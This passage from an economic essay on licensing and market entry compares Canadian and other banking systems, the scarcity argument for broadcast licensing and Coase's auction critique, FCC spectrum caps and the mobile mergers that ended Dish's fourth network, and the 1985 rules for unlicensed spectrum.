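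Carr and colleagues credit Canada's stability partly to its lack of deposit insurance before 1967, which gave depositors a reason to watch their banks. That cannot explain the contrast with the United States in the early 1930s, because federal deposit insurance did not begin there until 1934.

### The crisis of 2008

Bordo, Redish and Rockoff (2015), in *Why didn't Canada have a banking crisis in 2008*, argue that the banking structure each country chose in the early nineteenth century still mattered two centuries later. Canada's large banks had taken over most mortgage lending and investment banking, so a single regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), could see most of the risks. In the United States, many of the same risks built up in investment banks, mortgage companies and money-market funds, which had several regulators or none.

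Canada's one serious accident supports this argument. In August 2007 investors stopped buying about C$32 billion of short-term debt that companies outside the banking system had packaged, largely beyond OSFI's reach. But in 1985 a single federal regulator with few banks to watch did not prevent two regional banks in Alberta from failing, the first Canadian banks to fail since 1923. Both had lent heavily to the province's oil and property businesses.

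OSFI also set stricter rules than most regulators. It expected banks to hold capital equal to at least 10 percent of their risk-weighted assets, when the international minimum was 8 percent. It also generally limited a bank's total assets to 20 times its capital, while some European banks had assets of more than 30 times their capital. A government could impose either rule whether it had few banks or many.

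Mortgage rules probably mattered as much. Canadian banks had to insure any mortgage for more than 80 percent of a home's value, usually with a government agency, and the insurer refused the riskiest borrowers. Canada was not uniformly cautious, though. From 2006 until October 2008, the agency insured 40-year mortgages with no down payment. Canadian banks also came under less strain, because house prices fell by less than a tenth before recovering, compared with about 30 percent in the United States.

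As in the 1930s, the government helped the banks. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning research group, describes an offer to buy up to C$125 billion of insured mortgages, a guarantee of the banks' wholesale debts, and central bank loans at near-zero interest. The government eventually bought about C$69 billion of mortgages, and no bank used the guarantee. Because the state already insured these mortgages, buying them gave the banks cash without adding much to the taxpayers' risk. The American government also had to put new capital into hundreds of banks. The Canadian programme is good evidence that the country's banks needed cash in 2008, but it does not show that they were insolvent.

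### Concentrated banks that failed

Ireland and Iceland also had few banks and a single financial regulator, and their banks collapsed in 2008. Iceland's three largest banks, which made up most of the industry, had assets of about nine times the country's annual output. All three failed in the same week in October. They had raised money across Europe but had lent much of it to their own main shareholders. Irish banks had branches throughout the country, but they had all lent heavily on property during a boom. The government guaranteed the debts of six of them and eventually put in about €64 billion, roughly two-fifths of the country's annual output.

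These cases show that a few closely watched banks can still fail. They also show that an implicit guarantee can be too large for the country behind it to honour, as in Iceland, which could not have rescued its banks even if it had wanted to.

The number of banks is a separate matter from how widely each one spreads its lending. If ten banks each lent across all ten regions of the invented country, each would be as safe as a single national bank, so diversification does not require a monopoly. Canada had few banks, but the Alberta banks and Weyburn still got into trouble because each depended on one region. Large American banks got into trouble in 2008 despite having branches in many states, because house prices fell nationwide. Washington Mutual's failure that September was the largest bank failure in American history.

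Three American banks with combined assets of US$548 billion failed in 2023. According to the C.D. Howe Institute, a Toronto research group, they held more than the 25 banks that failed in 2008, even after adjusting for inflation. One of the three, Silicon Valley Bank, drew most of its deposits from technology companies and their investors, who withdrew their money together.

On this evidence, diversification protects banks from local trouble, while capital and lending rules do more to protect them from national trouble. Having few banks has probably also made supervision and rescue easier in Canada. But easier supervision did not prevent Ireland's banking crisis, and easier rescue can make owners less careful. If every bank is to be national, the expense of branch networks limits how many Canada can have, though there would still be room for more than six.

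### What Canadian customers pay

Canada's six largest banks hold about 93 percent of the industry's assets and are consistently more profitable than banks in most other advanced economies, according to *Productivity’s competitive edge* (Rogers, 2025), a speech by the Bank of Canada's second-in-command. Rogers, a former bank regulator, thinks those profits contribute to stability, much as the charter value argument holds. The heads of the big banks make a similar case. The Logic, a business news site, quotes National Bank's chief executive as saying that an oligopoly "is actually a good thing" because it helps lenders coordinate in a crisis.

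High profits do not prove that banks earn rent, since large banks may simply be efficient. A 2007 Bank of Canada report found the industry concentrated but competitive. The fees are harder to defend. Banks charged C$45 to C$48 when a customer's payment bounced, until the government capped the charge at C$10 from March 2026. The Logic reports one estimate that the cap saves customers up to C$600 million a year. Moving an investment account to another institution cost an average of C$150, according to MoneySense's *Canadians to see lower fees and simpler account transfers*. Rogers cites a survey in which 69 percent of Canadians had not changed their main bank in ten years.

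The government has tried since 2024 to admit more competitors, though it has also let some disappear. In March 2024 Royal Bank completed its purchase of HSBC's Canadian business, the country's seventh-largest bank, with the finance minister's approval. Three months later Parliament passed a first law on *open banking*, which lets customers share their account data with rival firms. The system still has no launch date. *Ottawa extends open banking principles to other sectors* (Brownell, 2026) reports that the industry is waiting for the finance department to choose an organisation to set the technical standards.

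Getting a bank licence in Canada can take years. The online broker Questrade applied in 2019 and received its licence in November 2025, according to MoneySense's *Generational shift brings competition to Canada’s banks*. OSFI was due to begin a pilot in June 2026 that aims to shorten the process to 16 to 18 months, according to Fasken's *Financial Services Regulatory Updates* (2026). Applicants must submit a credible plan for closing down if they fail, which makes it less risky to admit them. The government also proposed in 2025 to let a bank reach C$4 billion in equity, up from C$2 billion, before it must sell part of its shares to the public, according to Mondaq. That would give a small bank with one owner more room to grow.

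The federal budget of November 2026 would add competition to OSFI's mandate, Brownell reports. It would also raise the deposit insurance limit from C$100,000 to C$250,000, according to Global News' *Budget 2026 proposes 1st deposit insurance limit increase in 2 decades* (2026). The higher limit should help small banks most, because customers with large deposits have more reason to doubt that the government would rescue a small bank.

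## Scarcity as a reason to license: broadcasting and Coase's objection

Officials who refused a bank charter had to argue that another bank would do harm. Broadcasting regulators seemed to have a simpler reason for turning applicants away, because there were not enough frequencies for everyone. The Supreme Court accepted this reason and used it to uphold duties on broadcasters that it would not allow on newspapers. In 1959 the economist Ronald Coase argued that a shortage of frequencies did not oblige the government to choose who got them.

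### From interference to the Radio Act

Two stations on the same frequency drown each other out, and stations on slightly different frequencies can also interfere with each other. If their frequencies differ by 1,000 cycles per second, the listener hears a steady whistle at that pitch. American regulators therefore spaced radio channels 10 kilocycles (10,000 cycles per second) apart, and kept stations in the same city even further apart.

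The U.S. Supreme Court recounted the early history of radio licensing in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943). The Radio Act of 1912 required a licence from the Secretary of Commerce, and there was room for everyone while few people had transmitters. Regular broadcasting began around 1920, and by November 1925 almost 600 stations shared 96 channels and another 175 applications were pending. The Secretary, Herbert Hoover, made room for the stations by limiting their power and hours.

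The courts then ruled that Hoover had no authority to refuse a licence to a qualified applicant (1923) or to control a station's frequency, power or hours (April 1926). He stopped trying to regulate stations that July. Over the next seven months, almost 200 new stations went on the air and existing ones changed frequency and raised their power as they liked, with the result, the Court wrote, that "nobody could be heard."

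In February 1927 Congress passed a new Radio Act, which created the Federal Radio Commission. The commission could refuse a licence and had to judge applicants by the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The Communications Act of 1934 kept that standard and transferred licensing to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

### The scarcity argument in the Supreme Court

The 1943 case concerned contracts between local stations and the national networks. The FCC had announced that it would refuse a licence to any station whose contract gave a network too much control over the station's programmes. The networks argued that Congress had authorised the FCC only to prevent interference between signals, and that the rules violated their freedom of speech.

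Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for the Court, rejected both arguments. Interference limits the number of stations that can operate, so the government must refuse some people who want to broadcast. If two applicants for a frequency are both technically and financially qualified, the FCC cannot choose between them on engineering grounds and must compare the service each would give the public. Frankfurter imagined a town with room for two stations, where one man could obtain both licences and broadcast the same programmes on each. This would waste a frequency without causing any interference.

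The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969). A Pennsylvania station had broadcast an attack on the writer Fred Cook, and the FCC ordered it to give him time to reply. The Court reasoned that if 100 people want licences and there are only 10 frequencies, all 100 may have an equal right to one, but 90 must go without. It concluded that the government may therefore require the 10 to act partly on behalf of the 90, for instance by broadcasting views they disagree with.

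The broadcasters argued that frequencies were no longer scarce. The Court answered that demand for spectrum had grown along with the technology. It also said that existing stations had won their audiences and network ties with the help of a government licence, so a few empty channels would not put newcomers on equal terms. The second point is persuasive but has little to do with scarcity, since it would support duties on any company that got its start from a government favour.

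### Coase's objection

Coase (1959), in *The Federal Communications Commission*, accepted that frequencies were limited but thought this was a weak reason to license them. Land, labour and capital are limited too, and the government does not hold hearings to decide who may use land. Scarcity means that some people must go without, and in most markets prices determine who does.

Coase agreed that the airwaves had been chaotic in 1926, but he blamed the lack of property rights. The Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost Economics* quotes his comparison with land. It would also be chaotic if one person could plant a crop in a field, another could build a house on top of it, and a third could knock the house down to park cars. The cure is to give somebody the right to keep the others out. A government has to define and enforce this right, but it can sell it to the highest bidder instead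 of deciding who deserves it, as the law student Leo Herzel had proposed for broadcasting in 1951. The buyer can later resell the right.

Under Coase's scheme, a newcomer still could not use a frequency that belonged to someone else. But officials would no longer have to compare applicants' merits, and anyone who wanted to impose special duties on broadcasters would need a reason other than scarcity.

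Coase thought the FCC was also wrong to treat interference as something to minimise. Suppose one station could earn an extra $50,000 a year by raising its power, but the interference would cost its neighbour $30,000 a year. If the neighbour owns the right to a clear signal, the first station can buy its consent for $40,000 a year, and both gain. If the first station owns the right to the higher power, the neighbour would have to offer at least $50,000 a year to prevent a $30,000 loss, so it won't. The power goes up in both cases. A regulator who banned the interference would prevent a net gain of $20,000 a year.

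### How regulators and critics replied

*Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* (Hazlett, Porter and Smith, 2009) describes the hostile reception of Coase's objection. When Coase testified at the FCC in 1959, Commissioner Cross opened by asking whether it was "all a big joke". In 1962 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, commissioned a 200-page plan from Coase and two colleagues, then withheld it until 1995 because it feared the political reaction. In 1977, two commissioners said auctions had the same odds of being adopted as the Easter Bunny had of winning a horse race.

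The serious objection was *transaction costs*, the expense of finding the other parties, agreeing on terms and enforcing them. An FCC official wrote in 1965 that a market could not work because signals could interfere hundreds of miles away and there were hundreds of thousands of licensees. In the example above, if the station's signal disturbed 40 neighbours and negotiating with them cost $25,000, the deal would fall through because the parties would gain only $20,000 from it. It would then matter a great deal who held the right first.

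Coase recognized that bargaining costs money, but he argued that hearings and regulations do too and that officials also make mistakes, so one should compare the two systems as they really work. He was right that a flaw in markets does not by itself justify the FCC. But his theory could not show which system would cost less, and the answer probably varies. Two phone companies can easily negotiate over a boundary between their networks, while millions of people with small transmitters could not.

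The free-speech objection is harder to answer with prices. Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, conclude from the congressional debates of the 1920s that lawmakers worried less about economic waste than about a few companies controlling what Americans heard. In 1926 Representative Luther Johnson of Texas pointed out that if a trust bought every newspaper, its opponents could start new ones, but they could not start new radio stations if it bought the existing ones. An auction ends the shortage, because no bidder is left unsatisfied at the final price, but one rich bidder might win everything. Moss and Fein compare this to a market in votes, which would also end any shortage.

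Their objection is sound against auctions with no other rules, but it does not show that officials must choose the licensees. A government can hold an auction and limit how many licences each bidder may win. Hearings also create a political danger. Television networks, unlike newspaper publishers, had federal licences to lose. According to Hazlett and colleagues, an aide to President Nixon visited the heads of the three networks in 1970 to press for friendlier coverage, and reported that they were "very much afraid of us".

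### Hazlett's rival history

Coase believed that Congress had adopted the wrong system by mistake. Hazlett (1990), in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, argues that Congress understood property rights and rejected them because politicians and established broadcasters expected to gain more from licensing.

He points out that a market in frequencies already existed. Hoover's department let the buyer of a station take over its licence, and in 1926 AT&T sold the New York station WEAF for $1 million, of which $800,000 was for the frequency. That autumn, after a rival moved close to the frequency of WGN, the *Chicago Tribune*'s station, an Illinois state court ruled that WGN had acquired a right by using the frequency first. The judge told the rival to stay at least 50 kilocycles away. Within weeks Congress passed a resolution making broadcasters sign away any claim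 to own their frequencies.

Established stations did well under the new law. The Radio Commission generally favoured those with the longest service and the most money. In April 1927 it declined to make room for more stations by widening the broadcast band, saying that listeners would need new sets. Hazlett replies that listeners could have kept their old sets and missed only the new stations. The number of educational stations fell from 98 in 1927 to 43 in 1933. Politicians gained influence over a powerful new medium, partly through a rule that stations must treat rival candidates equally.

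Hazlett has shown that Congress knew about the alternative, but his evidence about motives is weaker. The largest broadcasters supported a losing bill that would have left licensing with Hoover's department. Moss and Fein add that the act barred foreigners from holding licences, which can't have helped the owners because it reduced the number of potential buyers. However, Hazlett (2014) notes in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, a sequel to the 1990 article, that Congress re-enacted the whole law in 1934. By then it had seen for seven years how the commission treated small and educational stations. Lawmakers may sincerely have feared a monopoly of opinion in 1927, but by 1934 they should have known that the system was not producing much variety.

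### The television plan of 1952

The number of stations depends partly on how the government divides the spectrum, and the FCC's television plan shows how much difference this can make.

The FCC stopped licensing new television stations in 1948 while it worked out how to prevent interference. In April 1952 it published a plan that allotted channels to nearly 1,300 communities. Twelve channels were in the VHF band, which existing sets could receive. The other 70 were in the higher UHF band, which hardly any sets could receive and where signals did not carry as well. Congress did not require manufacturers to include UHF tuners until the 1960s.

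The FCC wanted as many towns as possible to have their own station, which left each town with few VHF channels. Suppose six channels are available to three neighbouring cities that are too close together to reuse any of them. If the regulator gives each city two local stations, a household can watch two channels. If it instead licenses six powerful stations that each cover all three cities, the household can watch six, though it will see less local news.

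The effect was still visible in August 1968, in figures for commercial channels that the Supreme Court printed in a footnote to *Red Lion*.

| Television markets | VHF channels allotted | VHF channels per market | UHF channels allotted | UHF channels nobody had applied for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 largest | 40 | 4.0 | 45 | 1 |
| 50 largest | 157 | 3.1 | 163 | 27 |
| 100 largest | 264 | 2.6 | 297 | 84 |

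A national network needs a station in most large cities. Each had about three VHF channels, which left room for NBC, CBS and ABC but hardly for anyone else. A fourth network, DuMont, asked the FCC for a plan with more VHF stations in the big cities and was turned down. It closed in 1956. The plan the FCC adopted was probably not the only cause, since DuMont also lacked the radio profits that had supported NBC and CBS.

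Every VHF channel in the 100 largest markets was in use or had an applicant, while more than a quarter of the UHF channels were unused and had no applicant. The scarcity the Court described was therefore mostly of VHF channels. Estimates that Hazlett takes from the economist Harvey Levin support this. In 1975 the average VHF licence brought its owner about $1.7 million a year in rent, in 1985 dollars, and the average UHF licence about $63,000.

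### Hearings, lotteries and auctions

*Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (Hazlett, 1998) traces how the government changed its method of choosing licensees. The last row of the table adds a change Congress made in 1997.

| Period | Method | Who gained from a valuable licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1912–27 | First come, first served | The first user |
| From 1927 | Hearings to compare applicants | The winner, in return for promises about service |
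| 1984–89 | Lotteries for most mobile phone licences | The winner of the draw |
| From July 1994 | Auctions for most licences outside broadcasting | Mainly the Treasury |
| From 1997 | Auctions extended to new commercial broadcast stations | Mainly the Treasury |

Hearings became impractical when the FCC had to award 1,468 licences for the first mobile phone networks. Congress refused to allow auctions but agreed to lotteries. Applicants were supposed to show that they could run a phone company, so consultants sold them ready-made engineering plans, and nearly 400,000 applications arrived. Each had roughly a one in 280 chance of winning. Hazlett estimates that applicants wasted between $500 million and $1 billion, or about $1,250 to $2,500 per application. Many winners then sold their licences to real phone companies, which still had to pay the market price, but to the winners instead of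 the public.

Congress finally authorised auctions in 1993, when it needed revenue. The first began on 25 July 1994 and raised $617 million in five days from ten licences for paging services. The FCC offered all ten at once and kept the bidding open on every licence until nobody would raise a bid on any of them. A company outbid for one licence could therefore switch to another. By the end of 2008 the FCC had held 73 auctions and collected $52.6 billion, according to Hazlett and colleagues.

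Auctions proved that officials could define rights to spectrum clearly enough to sell them, which Coase's critics had denied. But a witness from Columbia Business School told the Senate that enthusiasts were overselling auctions, though they were a good approach. In 1996 the FCC let small companies pay in instalments, and some of them bid more than they could afford and went bankrupt. The government also still decides how much spectrum to auction, and may be tempted to keep it scarce to raise the price.

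Broadcasting was the main exception to spectrum auctions in 1993. Hazlett argues that politicians wanted to keep their influence over news and programmes, which phone companies did not produce. Moss and Fein's account fits the exception equally well, since lawmakers who feared a monopoly of opinion would also have worried more about broadcasting than about telephones. Even after 1997, existing stations kept the licences they had received without paying the government.

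### Cable, the internet and the law today

Cable television companies sent their programmes along a wire, so they needed no broadcast licence and could add a channel without taking a frequency from anyone. The FCC restricted cable in the large cities for much of the 1960s and 1970s, partly to protect local stations, before relaxing its rules. Cable also helped UHF broadcasters by delivering their pictures as clearly as other stations', and in 1986 Fox started a fourth network that lasted. Internet video later let channels reach viewers without a place on the local cable system. Money-market funds had got round the bank charter similarly, by offering customers a close substitute that the licence did not cover.

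The Supreme Court refused to extend the scarcity doctrine to broadcasting's competitors. In 1974 it struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right of reply in newspapers. In 1994 it held that cable did not have broadcasting's physical limits, and in 1997 it said the same of the internet.

The Court has not overruled *Red Lion*, so the government may still impose duties on broadcasters that it could not impose on a newspaper or a website. The government uses this power less than it once did. The FCC dropped its general fairness requirement in 1987, and in 2000 a federal appeals court ordered it to repeal the personal attack rules that *Red Lion* had upheld. Stations must still give rival candidates equal opportunities to appear.

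Benjamin (2002), a law professor, argues that courts should not treat scarcity as a reason to defer to the government when the government's own decisions have made the scarcity worse. The 1952 plan is a strong example. A court that accepted Benjamin's argument would have to ask how many stations a better plan could have allowed, a question judges have generally preferred to leave to the FCC.

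## Limits on holdings: spectrum caps, merger review and the number of mobile carriers

A government that assigns the frequencies mobile carriers need also largely decides how many carriers there can be. The FCC began in 1981 by fixing the number of licences in each area. It later limited how much spectrum one company could hold, and now it judges each purchase separately. Only three companies still run national networks, although the Justice Department tried to create a fourth.

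### From two licences to a cap

In 1981 the FCC decided to issue two cellular phone licences in each local market, with 20 megahertz (MHz) of spectrum per licence. It reserved one for established telephone companies. According to the FCC's *Policies Regarding Mobile Spectrum Holdings* (2012), the agency reasoned that having two licences in every market would make it harder for one company to dominate the country. In 1991 it barred anyone who controlled one of the licences from owning more than 5 percent of the other in the same area.

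In the early 1990s the FCC prepared to auction a new group of frequencies, known as PCS, for digital phones. The extra spectrum would make room for more carriers unless the existing ones bought it all. In 1994 the FCC therefore adopted a *spectrum cap*, a fixed limit on how much spectrum one company may hold in an area. The limit was 45 MHz across the cellular and PCS bands and a third band that dispatchers used. The FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review* (2002) describes the earlier fear that a carrier with too much spectrum could shut out rivals, or leave some of it idle to keep prices high.

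A cap on each company's holdings also sets a minimum number of companies. If an area has *T* MHz of usable spectrum and no company may hold more than *C*, it takes at least *T*/*C* companies, rounded up, to hold it all. The 1994 cap covered about 180 MHz. By 2026 the FCC counted 1,123 MHz as suitable for mobile service, and it now looks more closely at any purchase that would give one carrier 385 MHz or more. The 385 MHz threshold is not a cap, but the table treats it as one for comparison.

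| Ceiling | Spectrum covered (MHz) | Most one company may hold (MHz) | Fewest companies | Left for the last company if the others hold the maximum (MHz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 1994 | 180 | 45 | 4 | 45 |
| Cap as raised in 2001 | 180 | 55 | 4 | 15 |
| Cap of 1994 applied to today's spectrum | 1,123 | 45 | 25 | 43 |
| Threshold of 2026 treated as a cap | 1,123 | 385 | 3 | 353 |

Raising the cap from 45 to 55 MHz kept the minimum number of carriers at four, but the fourth could now have only 15 MHz, probably too little to compete with rivals holding 55. As the government releases more spectrum, a fixed cap requires more carriers to hold it all. No market could support 25 networks, so the FCC would have had to raise the cap eventually even if it had wanted to keep four carriers.

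The cap could not make companies enter a market. If only three companies had wanted to build networks in a town, 45 MHz would have gone unused. The FCC raised the cap to 55 MHz in rural areas in 1999, partly because it doubted that thinly populated places would attract many networks.

### Replacing the cap with a screen

A 1996 law requires the FCC to review its telecommunications rules every two years and repeal or modify those that competition has made unnecessary. By 2001 mobile phone service was growing fast and carriers were competing hard. The FCC concluded that it no longer needed the spectrum cap, because it and the Justice Department could examine mergers one at a time. It voted 3–1 that November to raise the cap to 55 MHz everywhere and abolish it on 1 January 2003.

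The cap had been preventing large carriers from acquiring more spectrum in some markets. Nobel (2001), in *FCC Loosens Spectrum Cap*, reported that Verizon Wireless, AT&T Wireless and VoiceStream were all at the 45 MHz limit in several markets, and that all three welcomed the vote to loosen it. The Bush administration had urged complete and immediate repeal, according to RCR Wireless' *Bush administration calls for spectrum cap repeal*.

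One weakness in the FCC's reasoning was that the competition it cited had grown up under the cap and may have depended on it. The FCC said in the same order that cities had little room for new entrants in the near term, because companies were already using most of the licences. Newcomers were therefore unlikely to replace carriers lost to mergers. In *FCC to dissolve spectrum cap by January 2003*, Gregson expected carriers to start looking for partners, and they did. Cingular bought AT&T Wireless in 2004 and Sprint merged with Nextel in 2005, which reduced the number of national carriers from six to four.

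Since 2004 the FCC has used a two-part *screen* to identify local markets where a deal needs closer review. One part measures concentration by summing the squares of the carriers' percentage shares, so four equal carriers score 2,500. If two of them merge, the score rises to 3,750, and any rise of 250 or more leads to further review. Under the other part, a deal gets further review if the buyer would hold about a third or more of the suitable spectrum. In 2014 the FCC added a stricter review for frequencies below 1,000 MHz, which travel farther and pass through walls more easily.

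The carriers disliked the uncertainty. AT&T complained that the threshold changed from one deal to the next, so that "we don't know how much spectrum we're allowed to hold." But the screen has let AT&T buy more than a strict limit of one-third would have allowed. When AT&T bought spectrum from the satellite and mobile company EchoStar in 2026, it exceeded the threshold for low frequencies in 354 local markets, home to about 65 percent of Americans. The FCC approved the purchase anyway, writing in *Applications of AT&T Mobility II LLC and EchoStar Corporation* (2026) that "our screens are not a hard cap".

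One of the FCC's reasons was that T-Mobile and Verizon also had plenty of spectrum in those markets. By that reasoning, each of the three carriers could justify its next purchase by citing the other two's holdings. The FCC also declined to weigh general complaints about concentration, because it looks at the specific markets in each deal. That approach can miss the combined effect of many deals that each look harmless.

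A fixed cap is harder to relax than case-by-case review, because the agency has to change a general rule after public comment or openly exempt one company from it. The FCC's commissioners voted to end the cap, with one dissenting, whereas in 2026 the head of an FCC bureau approved AT&T's purchase without changing any rule on how much a carrier may hold. Still, the cap lasted less than nine years, so a fixed number doesn't guarantee a lasting limit. Discretion can also make an agency stricter, as it did with AT&T in 2011.

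### A merger blocked and a merger allowed

In March 2011 AT&T agreed to buy T-Mobile USA, then the fourth-largest carrier, for $39 billion. The Justice Department sued in August to stop the purchase, the FCC's chairman also opposed it, and AT&T gave up in December. AT&T gave T-Mobile cash and spectrum as compensation. T-Mobile then won customers by dropping the two-year contracts that were standard in the industry, and it overtook Sprint.

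In April 2018 T-Mobile agreed to buy Sprint in a deal worth about $26 billion. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion*, the Justice Department and several states alleged that the merger would leave only three national carriers with their own networks. The department settled, allowing the merger on the condition that the two companies help Dish, a satellite television company with a large stock of unused spectrum, become the fourth such carrier. The deal closed in April 2020.

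According to Wireless Estimator's *Judge ends EchoStar's obligation to build its own mobile network* (2026), T-Mobile and Sprint had to hand over Sprint's prepaid brands, including Boost Mobile, to Dish and offer it at least 20,000 disused cell sites and 400 shops. Dish could also buy some of their spectrum, and its customers could use T-Mobile's network while Dish built its own.

Dish began with customers, spectrum and a court order in its favour, but it lost customers while building its network. According to the FCC, Dish had 9.4 million mobile subscribers in 2020 and about 7 million at the end of 2024. By May 2025 only 1.3 million of them were on Dish's own network. The rest used the networks of AT&T and T-Mobile, the companies Dish was meant to compete with.

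### How the fourth network ended

EchoStar, Dish's parent company, missed interest payments in May and June 2025. Under President Biden, the FCC had given Dish more time to build its network. The new FCC chairman, Brendan Carr, threatened to revoke the licences after SpaceX alleged that Dish "barely uses" its spectrum, according to Ars Technica's *FCC angers small carriers by helping AT&T and Starlink buy EchoStar spectrum* (2026).

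EchoStar agreed in August 2025 to sell 50 MHz to AT&T for about $23 billion, and a month later to sell spectrum to SpaceX for $17 billion, according to Total Telecom. The SpaceX sale later grew to 65 MHz and $19.6 billion. The FCC approved both sales on 12 May 2026. Two Dish companies, including the one that had built the network, filed for bankruptcy on 30 June (Jewett, *Dish Satellite TV and Wireless Businesses File for Chapter 11 Bankruptcy*, 2026). In July, at the Justice Department's request, a federal judge released EchoStar from its duty to run a network. The AT&T sale closed on 28 July, and the SpaceX sale is expected to close in 2027, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EchoStar, AT&T Close $23 Billion Spectrum Sale* (2026). Boost Mobile still exists, with 7.5 million subscribers, but it will run largely on AT&T's network.

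It is disputed whether the government ended the fourth network or only hastened its end. Three tower companies are suing Dish for more than $5.5 billion because it stopped paying rent. Dish says the FCC forced it to sell its spectrum, which made it impossible to carry on, but American Tower says it chose to sell. The missed payments show that EchoStar was in difficulty in any case. But a company whose licences are under threat will find it hard to borrow, so Carr's pressure probably made a recovery less likely.

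The Rural Wireless Association and two consumer advocacy groups, Public Knowledge and the Open Technology Institute, objected that the sales removed a potential fourth network. The FCC answered that EchoStar had only 1.2 percent of the country's mobile connections. That figure understates its share of phone users, since the total of 579 million connections is far larger than the population. The FCC is still right that EchoStar was a minor competitor in 2025. The stronger objection is that the sales removed the competition EchoStar might have offered later, which the 2020 settlement was meant to create. The FCC also pointed out that mobile service prices fell 3.6 percent in the year to March 2026, but this does not show how far they would have fallen with a fourth network.

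AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon now have the only national networks, but SpaceX may add another. The FCC (2026) has allowed it to use EchoStar's spectrum from satellites, ground masts or both. In October 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy more licences so that its signals would reach inside buildings, and said this would make it "a major mobile carrier in the U.S.", according to CBS News' *SpaceX says Starlink is set to become a "major mobile carrier"*. Oberoi (2026), in *Starlink Mobile's latest move could spell trouble for the big three carriers*, puts the price at $8 billion and warns that SpaceX still faces major infrastructure problems.

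The licences in that purchase are in the 800 MHz band. The 2020 settlement had set aside spectrum in the same band for Dish. In 2023 Dish asked the court for more time to buy it, according to the Justice Department's *United States' Response to Defendant Dish Network Corp.'s Motion for Relief* (2023), but it never bought the spectrum. T-Mobile's 800 MHz licences went instead to the investment firm Grain, under the FCC's *Applications of T-Mobile USA, Inc. and Grain Management, LLC* (2026). SpaceX is probably buying the same licences. If so, spectrum that the government once intended for a fourth carrier may yet go to one, though not through the settlement.

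### Keeping a competitor and creating one

The two merger cases suggest that regulators can preserve a competitor more easily than they can create one. When they blocked AT&T's purchase of T-Mobile in 2011, T-Mobile already had a network, shops and millions of customers, and the number of national carriers stayed at four for another eight years. Dish had to build a network from nothing while renting capacity from rivals that would gain if it failed. It also needed officials' support for most of a decade, and the FCC changed its position when the administration changed.

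Blocking a merger preserves a competitor only as long as that competitor can survive alone. Sprint was falling behind its rivals by 2018, and blocking its merger with T-Mobile might have left the United States with a fourth carrier too weak to hold prices down.

Regulators have created lasting entrants before. Sprint's mobile business and VoiceStream, which became T-Mobile USA, both grew from the PCS licences that the FCC auctioned in the 1990s, when the cap stopped the cellular companies from buying all of them. But most Americans didn't yet have a mobile phone, so a new company could grow without taking customers from other carriers. By 2020 nearly everyone had one, so Dish had to win its customers from established carriers.

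### Prices and investment with three carriers or four

Valletti, Genakos and Verboven's *Evaluating market consolidation in mobile communications* compared prices and investment across 33 mostly rich countries from 2002 to 2014. It found that customers paid more in more concentrated markets. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, the paper estimated that a merger reducing four equal carriers to three would raise bills by 16.3 percent on average, and each remaining carrier's investment by 19.3 percent.

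A simple comparison of countries could mislead, because high prices may attract new carriers. The economists allowed for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide trends. According to VoxEU, they also used changes in the regulation of termination rates, the fees carriers charge one another for connecting calls. Those changes affected how easily newcomers could enter and grow. This method isolates the effect of concentration only if the fees did not affect bills in some other way. That is a strong assumption, because the fees are also part of carriers' income.

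Supporters and opponents of mergers can both cite the study. The director of CERRE, a Brussels research centre that published a version of it, said European merger policy had often put low prices ahead of investment. But the 19.3 percent increase in investment is per carrier, and a merger would leave one fewer carrier. If four carriers each invested $100 million a year, they would invest $400 million in total, while three investing $119.3 million each would invest about $358 million, or 10 percent less. Each of the three would have to invest a third more to keep the total the same. The economists found no conclusive effect on total investment, so the study does not show that customers who pay higher bills would get more investment in return. Three carriers might still spend the money better, since they would build fewer overlapping masts.

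Mergers between European mobile carriers have had mixed effects on prices. A 2015 study by the European Commission and the Dutch and Austrian regulators compared the Netherlands and Austria, where carriers had merged, with countries where none had. Relative to those countries, prices rose in the Netherlands after a 2007 merger reduced the number of carriers from four to three, but not in Austria after a 2006 merger reduced it from five to four. In 2018 BEREC, the body of European telecoms regulators, found some evidence of higher prices for new customers after later mergers from four carriers to three in Austria, Ireland and Germany. Such comparisons depend on finding countries where prices would have moved in the same way without a merger, which is difficult when carriers in every country are changing their networks and tariffs.

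In December 2024, Britain's competition authority cleared the merger of Vodafone and Three, which reduced the number of mobile network operators from four to three. The companies had promised to spend about £11 billion on their joint network and to hold some tariffs down for three years. The regulator can check whether they make the promised investment, but nobody can observe how much they would have spent as rivals.

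## Open access under technical rules: unlicensed spectrum

While the FCC was deciding how many companies could run mobile networks, it let anyone transmit on certain other frequencies, known as *unlicensed spectrum*. The equipment must be approved and obey technical limits, such as a maximum power. Nobody needs permission to use a Wi-Fi router, for example, and the FCC doesn't limit how many companies may make them.

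### The 1985 decision

Americans had been able to use very weak transmitters without a licence since 1938. The FCC's *Amendment of the rules to authorize spread spectrum and other wideband emissions* (1985) allowed much stronger unlicensed transmitters in bands near 915, 2,450 and 5,800 MHz. These bands were unattractive to anyone who needed a clear signal because microwave ovens and industrial heaters already leaked energy into them.

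The new devices had to use *spread spectrum*, which distributes a signal over many frequencies. Some devices spread the signal over a wide band at once, while others hop from one narrow channel to the next. By the mid-1990s the rules required hopping devices near 2,450 MHz to use at least 75 channels. A device that divides its time equally among 75 channels is on each one only about 1.3 percent of the time, so it barely disturbs anyone else using that channel.

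The rules also limited transmitters to 1 watt, and antennas could normally focus the signal no more than fourfold, making it as strong as one from a 4-watt transmitter without focusing. In open space, a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance, so a 4-watt signal is as strong at 100 metres as a million-watt television signal is at 50 kilometres. Walls and trees shorten its reach further.

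The FCC checks device designs rather than users. A manufacturer sends a sample of each model to a laboratory and, once the model is approved, may sell as many as it likes. If testing costs $20,000 and the company sells a million units, approval adds two cents to the cost of each. Products must therefore meet a standard to enter the market, but the companies that make them face hardly any barrier.

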